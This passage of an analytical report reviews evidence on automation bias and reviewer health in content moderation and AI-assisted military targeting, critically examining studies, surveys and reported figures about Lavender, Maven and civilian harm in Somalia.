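The indirect evidence is mixed. Snapchat's moderators worked faster with highlighting without making more mistakes, while the crowd workers who saw only the name of the insulted group took longer without becoming more accurate. At Anoki, a review took a median of 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without. But extra time didn't seem to replace the flags, because even the unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes found the product wrong in only 35% of scenes, while the majority of reviewers with flags marked 65% of scenes in the same ads.

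Time may still matter. People in these studies could mostly set their own pace, and they may have spent longer on some items because those items were hard. A moderator who needs 30 seconds but is allowed only 20 is in a different position from one who chooses to stop after 20.

Beck and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' judgements also changed with the order in which they saw the items. Agarwaal and colleagues looked at how their two unaided reviewers' judgements changed over the 60 ads. The table gives the share of scenes in which each reviewer marked the product as wrong.

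| Reviewer | First 20 ads | Middle 20 ads | Last 20 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the ads, flags hidden | 31% | 37% | 30% |
| Had seen the ads before, flags hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| The same person, flags visible | 61% | 50% | 59% |

The returning reviewer's median time per ad also fell, from 4.4 minutes to 1.5, when the flags were hidden. This looks like fading attention, as Agarwaal and colleagues interpret it, but this person was seeing the ads for the second time and may just have been bored with them. The newcomer sped up as well, from 4.3 minutes to 2.5, but marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. One decline and one null result are weak evidence, especially since the researchers added this analysis after reading the results.

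The returning reviewer's marks stayed fairly steady when flags were visible. This may be because flags keep a tired person alert or because a tired person keeps accepting them, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

At 18 seconds a post, each moderator in the Snapchat experiment worked for roughly 12 hours, long enough for fatigue to appear. Calabrese and colleagues have published the moderators' anonymised decisions. If the files preserve the order of the posts, someone could check whether moderators confirmed more wrong flags towards the end.

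### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The experiments closest to military target review use pictures of aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants had to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look.

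In each test round, the participant answered first. In most rounds, the participant then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time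 for those with a perfect score.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because following correct advice is good. Following advice of unknown quality may also have been sensible. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer.

After AI advice, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This increase can't be attributed to the time limit alone, because the difficulty levels also differed in how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last.

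Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against the guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with an estimated 18.2% for the comparison group.

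Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser deserved their trust. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the researchers described it as still in training. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training might explain it, but admit they can't prove this. Timing may also have contributed, since the comparison group took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets took it in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have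 been more diligent than the rest.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis, so the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected the advice. The rate at which people refused a useful correction could be much lower.

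Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other recent work they cite, by Lushenko and Sparrow, is about how cadets and officers view AI and how much they trust it. The participants in their experiment were cadets, who are still students, and they took part for a little course credit with no lives at stake. Experienced analysts might do better because they know the material, or worse because they have seen the software be right many times.

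Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas a moderator opens an item that software has already flagged. Answering first probably helps people resist bad advice, because it gives them something to compare the machine's answer with. A military that wanted this protection could hide the software's label until the analyst had recorded a judgement, but each item would take longer.

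The cadets' results don't contradict the accounts of moderators who described following the software's cues mechanically. Unlike those moderators, participants in the aircraft experiment had no orders to follow the AI and didn't lose pay for being slow. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even unbiased personnel could make errors under procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

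## What health studies find in people who review violent material

Commercial moderators do the same work as the people in these experiments, but for months or years instead of a few hours, and some become ill. Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at work (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026, *No Evidence of Protection*). People with PTSD have unwanted memories of a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and feel constantly on guard.

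Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to distressing details of other people's trauma can count as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Seeing those details on a screen counts only if it is part of the person's work, so a moderator can qualify for the diagnosis after watching videos that wouldn't count for an ordinary user.

It isn't clear how many moderators have PTSD. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found that only a few recent studies had tried to measure reviewers' well-being, and that researchers hardly agree on what to measure.

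### Diagnoses and questionnaire scores

To diagnose PTSD, a clinician interviews the patient and checks each symptom against the manual. On a screening questionnaire, people rate their own symptoms, and everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off counts as a probable case. Screening is much cheaper but less exact. Some surveys only ask workers whether they need more support, and the answers are weak evidence of how many are ill.

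*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area with both a questionnaire and an interview. Five (26.3%) scored as probable PTSD cases on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers found current PTSD in one (5.3%).

The questionnaire may have produced false alarms, but the two methods also seem to have measured different things. The questionnaire covered trauma from any part of a person's life, while the interviewers' ratings appear to cover only trauma from work. A moderator with PTSD from a car crash could count as a case on the questionnaire but not in the interviewers' ratings. The sample was also so small, with one case among 19 people, that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%.

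Unlike most others, this study has a comparison group, made up of 26 data labellers and technical support workers with similar pay, hours and education. On the questionnaires, 15.4% of this group scored as probable PTSD cases. For probable depression, the figure was 30.8%, compared with 42.1% of the moderators. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The comparison workers were more likely than the moderators to drink at hazardous levels (38.5% against 10.5%).

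The interviews showed a clearer difference. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison workers did. The paper bases its claim that moderators were eight times as likely to have one on this difference. Moderators' PTSD symptoms were also more severe, but only one of the 26 comparison workers had seen anything at work that could count as trauma, so at most one could have had work-related PTSD symptoms.

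Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these, 25.9% scored as probable PTSD cases and 48.5% as probably depressed. (The paper's text at one point gives 47.8% as the PTSD figure for the whole sample, but its table shows that this is the share among the 90 people who reported a trauma.) The paper compares the depression figure with general-population rates of 2% to 10%, but those rates count diagnosed depression, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. A better baseline is the 30.8% of support workers who exceeded the cut-off for depression on the same questionnaire, though they lived in a different country.

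Two British surveys measured general psychological distress with a ten-item questionnaire, the CORE-10. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey inside one company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part.

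| Study | Moderators | Method | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188, mostly in Europe | Distress questionnaire | None | 34.6% moderate to severe |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160, mostly in Asia | Distress questionnaire | None | 24.4% moderate to severe |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 166, international | PTSD questionnaire | None | 25.9% probable cases |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19, United States | PTSD questionnaire | 26 support workers and labellers | 26.3%, against 15.4% |
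| Gauthier and colleagues | The same 19 | Clinical interview | The same 26 | 5.3%, against 0% |

The share of moderators counted as distressed also depends on the cut-off. In the first British survey, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, but 53% of the same moderators exceeded the lower threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups.

### Who ends up in the sample

The rate was 34.6% in the first survey and 24.4% in the second, which nearly everyone in one company answered. Spence and DeMarco suspect that people traumatised by the job were keener to answer the first survey. This is plausible, but the lower rate doesn't prove it, because the second sample was also younger, more male and newer to the job.

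Plaintiffs are a much more strongly selected group. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. They had worked for the contractor Sama and were among some 185 people suing Sama and Meta. Their lawyers filed the diagnoses with a Kenyan court.

A doctor made these diagnoses, so they are better evidence about each person than a questionnaire score, but they are poor evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and that half of those 200 join a lawsuit, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Then 100 of the 180 claimants, or 56%, have PTSD, so even correct diagnoses would suggest a rate nearly three times the true 20%. Claimants also have a financial reason to report symptoms, and a court may want to hear from a psychiatrist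 the defendants chose.

Union surveys have a milder version of this problem, because moderators in touch with a union are probably unhappier with their employer than the average moderator. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (2025) reports that 80.7% of 206 moderators wanted their employers to do more for their mental health. That figure measures how many wanted more support, not how many had symptoms.

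Surveys of current staff can underestimate harm, because people who become too ill to work have already left. This may be why the first British survey found no more distress among long-serving moderators than among newer ones. The Kenyan claimants had left their jobs, so they include people a workplace survey would miss.

### Which part of the job does the harm

The amount of violent material moderators see is an obvious possible cause of their distress. In both British surveys, moderators who saw something distressing every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly. At the company, the gap was nearly five points on a 40-point scale. However, moderators decided for themselves what counted as distressing. Someone already anxious may notice more of it, in which case the distress would partly explain the reported exposure.

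Gauthier and colleagues asked about hours per day instead, and found no clear link with PTSD or depression. They warn that most of their moderators spent about four hours or less a day on such material, perhaps because employers limit it. Hardly any spent eight hours, so the study can't show what effect that would have.

Working conditions may matter as much as the material. In Spence and colleagues' survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the analysis included supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. The paper concludes that support softens the effect of exposure. Showing this would require testing whether exposure does less harm to people with supportive colleagues, but the researchers only added the factors as separate predictors. Distress may also make people feel guilty about breaks.

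The evidence on secrecy is limited. Among the international moderators, those who had discussed their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Non-disclosure agreements could cause this by cutting people off from help. But depressed people also tend to withdraw, and the smaller American sample didn't show this pattern.

Researchers and unions also blame quotas, lack of control and insecure work. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute a mental health crisis among African moderators to systemic factors. None of the surveys in the table tests the effect of a quota, which would be hard to separate from the effect of exposure because a moderator who must review twice as many videos will usually see about twice as many violent ones. Accuracy targets can also add to exposure. UNI Global Union found that at some companies, moderators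 who misjudged a disturbing video had to watch it again until they gave the right answer.

Lack of control and insecure pay can occur together. Two moderators told the union that they could switch off the worst material, but then received few or no tasks and earned nothing for that time. Spence and colleagues didn't ask who employed their moderators, so they couldn't measure the effect of insecure work in general. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international ones $30,000 or less, yet their PTSD questionnaire rates were almost identical. One group had only 19 people, so this only hints that good pay doesn't prevent the harm.

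Experiments have separated at least two causes, seeing a disturbing image and having to make a decision about it. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) describes three experiments with 668 participants in total. In the first two, some people judged what the images showed while others judged how they were composed. In the third, the comparison group only looked. Having to decide about the content never made people feel worse, and in the third experiment the people who only looked had the larger rise in negative mood. These decisions had no consequences for anyone, so the experiments can't show what it is like to make a decision that matters.

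### Protections and what they cost

The best-known way to protect reviewers is to show them less of the material. Reviewers can blur an image or turn it grey, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for text with *HateBuffer*, a system that hides the group a hateful comment attacks and replaces offensive words with milder ones. In one example, Korea's "downfall" became its "embarrassing moment".

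Eighty people, 11 of whom had some moderation experience, judged 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the original text, a second saw it with the target hidden, and a third saw a milder paraphrase. The fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original.

The work clearly affected people. On a mood scale from −24 to +24, the group that saw the original text fell from 12.00 to 1.95 in a session that included about 18 minutes of moderating. The other groups ended up no better in mood or fatigue, even though they rated the comments as less hateful. Yet 75% of the paraphrase group said the paraphrasing protected their well-being, so Park and colleagues would have reported a success if they had only asked people whether it helped.

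Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and the differences weren't significant. According to the paper, the system did not compromise accuracy, but groups of 20 are too small to be sure of that. Accuracy was four percentage points lower when the target was hidden, but the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point drop to a four-point gain. The reported improvement in recall could also be due to chance.

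Paraphrasing raised the average time for 100 comments from 18 minutes to 26, or from about 11 seconds per comment to 16. Reviewers on a fixed quota would struggle to fit in the extra five seconds per comment.

Tests of blurring have had mixed results. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could uncover parts of a blurred image felt less distress. More recently, a team that shares members with McDonough's had people act as moderators and found that neither fixed blurring nor greyscale reduced anxiety, bad mood or intrusive memories. Participants who saw blurred pictures said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

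Blurring images can help moderators only if they leave the blur on. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they often turned it off because they couldn't see enough to label images precisely, which lowered their performance scores.

Other protections have done no better. Guides for journalists suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues asked half of their 202 participants to try this, and it made no difference to their mood, anxiety or intrusive memories. They also mention an earlier study in which pictures of baby animals during breaks increased experienced moderators' stress. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, staff who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering) but no less general distress.

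All these experiments are short. A method that does nothing for someone's mood after half an hour might still help over a year, and the reverse is possible too. Limiting how long people spend on violent material is a more direct approach, but it requires more reviewers for the same queue. UNI Global Union wants such limits, and Gauthier and colleagues recommend them.

### Whether distress changes decisions

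There is very little evidence on whether reviewers' health is related to the accuracy of their decisions. None of the surveys in the table measured accuracy, and the accuracy studies described earlier didn't track reviewers' health.

Many moderators report numbness. Moderators interviewed for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) described cynicism and detachment. A moderator in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that watching someone cut their own arms now felt no different from watching someone eat.

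Numbness and distress could affect moderators' decisions in different directions. A numb moderator might underrate violence and leave it up, confirm every flag because she no longer cares, or judge more consistently because nothing upsets her. A distressed one might look away, like Claudia in Colombia, who covered her screen when a video triggered her phobia. Distress plainly reduced her checking, but she is one person with an unusual fear.

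*HateBuffer* measured both mood and accuracy. The groups that saw softened comments rated them as less hateful without becoming clearly less accurate, so a weaker reaction to a comment doesn't necessarily change the decision about it. However, the study compared groups and wasn't designed to test whether the people who felt worst made the most mistakes. Large employers could test this fairly cheaply by comparing their existing audits with regular, confidential health questionnaires. Moderators would need a guarantee that they wouldn't lose their jobs over a bad result. At the company in Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about confidentiality were also the most distressed.

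### Drone crews and analysts

Armed drone crews, who watch people on a screen and sometimes kill them, are the nearest military equivalent with published health data. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*. As in Seattle, the questionnaire found several times as many cases as medical records did. It put 4.3% of the operators in the range for PTSD, while Air Force records gave less than 1%.

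Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses in the two groups. This suggests that distance doesn't protect drone pilots from the mental health problems other pilots have. But medical records leave out problems that pilots don't take to a doctor, and pilots who report symptoms risk being grounded.

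The 4.3% rate for drone operators and the 25.9% rate for moderators are not a reliable measure of the two jobs' relative harm. The studies used different questionnaires and cut-offs, the Air Force screens its recruits, and operators may not trust a survey by their employer.

Intelligence analysts who study drone footage resemble target reviewers more closely than pilots do, because they identify people and objects but don't fire weapons. But an analyst who follows one man for days may see his children, and later the strike and the bodies. Findings about these analysts, or about drone crews, may not apply to someone who sees each candidate target for a few seconds.

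### Seeing harm and being responsible for it

Besides PTSD, this work could cause *moral injury*, which is lasting distress at having done, or allowed, something one believes to be wrong. Moral injury typically involves guilt, shame and a sense of betrayal, while PTSD more often involves fear. A person can have both.

A moderator who watches a video of a murder and removes it may have nightmares, but she did nothing wrong. Suppose instead that an officer spends 20 seconds on a screen with a man's name, a score and a phone number, and approves him as a target, as some Israeli officers say they did. The officer has seen nothing disturbing, but if the software had the wrong man, the officer has helped to kill an innocent person, and perhaps his family.

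This work might not even qualify the officer for a PTSD diagnosis, because a name and a score contain no distressing details of a traumatic event. A survey that covers only PTSD could therefore find the team healthy. Neither the British surveys nor Gauthier and colleagues measured moral injury, so their rates can't be used to predict it.

Moderators can also suffer moral injury, for example when policy requires them to leave up a video they believe will get someone hurt. A strike can't be undone, unlike most moderation mistakes, but the officer shares responsibility for it with the commander who authorised it and the lawyer who advised. Sharing responsibility may ease the officer's guilt, or it may only make further strikes easier to approve.

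An officer's distress could depend largely on what they find out after a strike. An officer who isn't told the result may have little to feel guilty about until a news report names the dead years later. In Spence and colleagues' survey, moderators who heard how their work helped users were less distressed. A target reviewer given honest feedback, however, would sometimes learn that a wrong approval had killed someone.

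## What is known of human review in AI-assisted targeting

The claim that Israeli officers approved targets in about 20 seconds comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The article relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the extract on Progressive Hub, had all served in the war in Gaza and worked with targeting software.

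Many outlets repeated the story but added almost no evidence. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were all anonymous and that it couldn't verify what they said.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their characteristics matched those of suspected militants. People with high scores became potential targets. According to Fortune's summary, the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

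Early in the war, the army gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists and didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. Longreads (2024) reprints a passage in which one officer describes the human role as often only a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

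The famous figure is one officer's estimate of their own usual review time. Common Dreams quotes a source called B. as saying that a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds", but B. may be the same officer. Nobody seems to have timed the reviews.

Officers presumably checked the target's sex because the armed groups have few or no women fighters, so a woman on the list would be an obvious mistake. The check misses any man the software has wrongly identified as a militant.

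How much this matters depends on how many such men there were. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was 90% accurate. Common Dreams gives that figure in a passage about people "slated for assassination" who didn't belong to Hamas's military wing, so it is apparently the software's precision, meaning the share of people it marked who did belong.

At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who weren't militants. Suppose a fifth of those 3,700 were women (an invented share). Officers who checked only for sex would reject 740 names and approve 36,260, including 2,960 people listed by mistake. The error rate among approved names would be 8.2%, slightly better than with rubber-stamping.

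Even the 10% error rate depends on who counts as a militant. Fortune mentions that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to classify such workers as militants.

The officers said they checked so quickly because the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance. The length of the list doesn't by itself explain 20-second checks. At that speed, ten officers working eight-hour days could check 37,000 names in under three days. At ten minutes per name, 50 officers working the same hours would need a little over 15 days. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has said that officers reviewed the whole list or that it stayed the same, and an army at war may not have 50 officers to spare. The second reason seems more important, and it seems to reflect a decision about how much checking a junior suspect was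 worth.

At least one senior officer wanted quicker approvals before the war. Abraham identified the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book published under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The book proposes a machine that would remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software can find targets without reducing human review, but it can speed up approvals only if reviewers do less for each target or have better tools.

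### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military replied that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary (2024), the military's position is that the software's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

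Both accounts could be partly true, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. The rules may also have been looser in the first weeks of the war, which most of the testimony covers, or stricter for senior commanders than for the junior men who made up most of the list. "Examine independently" is also vague enough to include an analyst who opens a file alone and confirms only that the target is a man.

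The conflict over what happened after the 20 seconds is harder to resolve. Defenders of the Israeli system say a fuller review followed, but the officer in Abraham's report spent the 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, which sounds like a late step. Other people may then have chosen the weapon and estimated how many civilians would die. But if they assumed the man had been correctly identified, nobody after the first officer was checking for the error that Lavender made one time in ten.

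The testimony deserves more weight than the reply on this point because it is specific and the reply, a statement of the rules, doesn't contradict it. But the testimony isn't enough to treat 20 seconds as the army's average.

### Where Maven's numbers come from

The American system is better documented, though its best-known numbers are easy to misread. Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. It later produced the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that shows detections, video, maps and intelligence reports on one screen. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the fullest public history of Maven, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

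*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a policy report, repeats the claim that 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000. It compares a team from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the staff that targeting required in 2003. The comparison probably first appeared in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps adopted the software. Vision of Humanity traces it to Scarlet Dragon, a series of army exercises, so the 20 people were taking part in an exercise, while the 2,000 were preparing an invasion. People may be more likely to approve a target wrongly in an exercise, because the mistake kills nobody.

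The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour seems to come from the same study, where it was the corps's goal, not a measured speed. *Van monnikenwerk tot een muisklik*, an article in the Dutch magazine Nieuwe Revu, turns it into a prediction that a single operator will make up to 1,000 decisions an hour, which allows 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared the work, they would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people had to read every item.

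GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson for the third number, a rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, were added. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that these models don't find the targets but speed up the steps around a decision. The figure is for how many targets the system can "process", and it isn't clear whether this includes a person's review. If it does, and the team stays the same size, each target gets a fifth of the time it had before.

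Actual wartime output has been much lower, at least in Ukraine. From 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets, which it passed to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest". Kraus reports totals of 70 on some days and a record of 267 in one day. A team of 20 working eight hours each could have spent at most 36 minutes on each of those 267, and less if the analysts also looked at many candidates that they rejected.

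| Queue | Assumed staffing | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, early in the war | None (one officer's estimate) | 20 s |
| Maven, 1,000 decisions an hour | 20 people, one reader per item | 72 s |
| The same | 20 people, two readers per item | 36 s |
| The same, in Nieuwe Revu's version | One operator | 3.6 s |
| Maven, 1,000 targets a day | 20 people for 8 hours | 9.6 min |
| Maven, 5,000 targets a day | 20 people for 8 hours | 1.9 min |
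| Maven in Ukraine, record day | 20 people for 8 hours | At most 36 min |

Only the first row of the table is testimony. The rest are calculated from an exercise, a goal, a reported capacity and a count of results, and nobody has said that a team of 20 handled the daily totals. The range, from under four seconds to over half an hour, shows how little can be concluded about Maven's reviewers from the published numbers.

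### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's book has one of the few descriptions of an American officer reviewing Maven's output. The officer, an artillery targeter, was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. According to GZERO Media, he clicked "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had picked them.

This may be as damning as it sounds, but that depends on how often he clicked something else, which neither Kraus nor GZERO Media mentions, and on the software's precision at the time. Kraus reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time when the military first used it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites lower figures from Manson's book, with accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Someone who accepted everything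 from those early models would have been wrong most of the time. The targeter probably used a later version, whose precision on his material isn't public.

The lack of reasons for each nomination is more worrying than the speed. Without them, a targeter can still recognise a tank on the screen, but cannot recognise a building as a target when the software has linked it to a headquarters through intercepted calls.

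The US maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. In the same post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, he wrote that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. His statement is compatible with the targeter's account, since the commander decides later. But if the targeter has accepted a wrong nomination without checking it, the commander sees a target that an analyst has apparently confirmed.

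A 2019 raid in Syria shows that a strike can go wrong even when a human commander makes the decision. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts the raid from Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR. US special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

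If this account is right, Maven was being used to find vehicles and correctly detected one, but the commander mistakenly judged it a threat in the middle of a raid. An audit of Maven's output would have marked this detection correct.

Some officers expect the human role to shrink. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, told Manson that all of this would eventually be automated.

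### Reviewing targets in Iran

American officials have published many strike counts from the 2026 war with Iran but very little about how anyone reviewed the targets. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The time spent reviewing each target can't be calculated from this count, because analysts may have checked many of the targets months or years before the war. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

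The strike of 28 February on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab is the most informative case about human review. According to Hudson, Iranian authorities have put the death toll at between 155 and more than 175, most of them pupils and teachers. An initial US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon has not published a final conclusion.

The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show the change. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error.

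These explanations could all be true. Someone failed to update a map, software may then have used it to nominate the site, and the reviewers didn't catch the mistake. If they consulted the same map, they would have needed other evidence to spot the error, such as a recent photograph of the site on a school day. It isn't public whether they had such evidence or had time to ask for it.

One military writer is franker than the officials about the effect of speed. In an article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, the writer argues that at the tempo of recent American operations a "human in the loop" becomes a bottleneck, and that the commander can supervise and intervene but can no longer meaningfully originate every decision. The article presents this as a change Australia has yet to make, so the description is unlikely to be a critic's exaggeration. But it is an argument about what fast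 operations require and includes no observations of reviewers at work. It is also in tension with Cooper's assurance, because although a commander who can't originate every decision may still approve every strike, the approval then means less.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

If reviewers approve wrong strikes because they hurry or trust the software too much, civilian deaths might rise where armed forces introduce it. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked for such a rise in Somalia and published the results with The Intercept in November 2026. Airwars's version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017 and compares the two years before with the two years after.

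| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Bot Mutiny's summary gives the counts and the casualty shares, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them. Civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

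Only those 19 could be evidence of worse review of each target, and even they may not be. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by six or seven percentage points, but with samples of 64 and 153 strikes the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance alone could have produced the difference.

The analysis also can't separate Maven from other changes. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2019) reported that this lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians. A retired general told the outlet that the burden of proof had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without AI.

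The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived in Somalia, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Airwars could partly separate the effects of the rules and Maven by splitting that period at March 2017. If civilian deaths per strike had already risen by the autumn, before Maven arrived, the rules would be the more likely cause.

December 2017 is also a doubtful starting point. Kraus recounts that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it, then came to use it over time with help from a contractor. Some of the "after" strikes therefore took place with Maven switched off, and nobody outside the military knows which ones.

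Airwars counts civilian deaths using local news, social media, official statements and leaked or released documents (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from its better-sourced incidents, while US forces admit to five. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower estimate for the whole period, so it probably includes weaker reports as well. Including them is defensible if the quality of reporting stayed the same throughout.

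Shabibi acknowledges most of these limits, writing in the Intercept version that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's modest central claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, seems right. The same data also give no good evidence that Maven increased harm per strike. They are consistent with Maven helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes, but they are also consistent with looser rules.

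A stronger study would use the dates on which sites received Maven. The software reached more than 60 sites in 2018, presumably not all on the same day. Researchers could compare changes in civilian harm at sites that had just received it with changes over the same months at sites that didn't have it yet. A new presidential policy that applied everywhere would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. Neither the dates nor the list of strikes that used AI is public.

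### Figures that armed forces have not published

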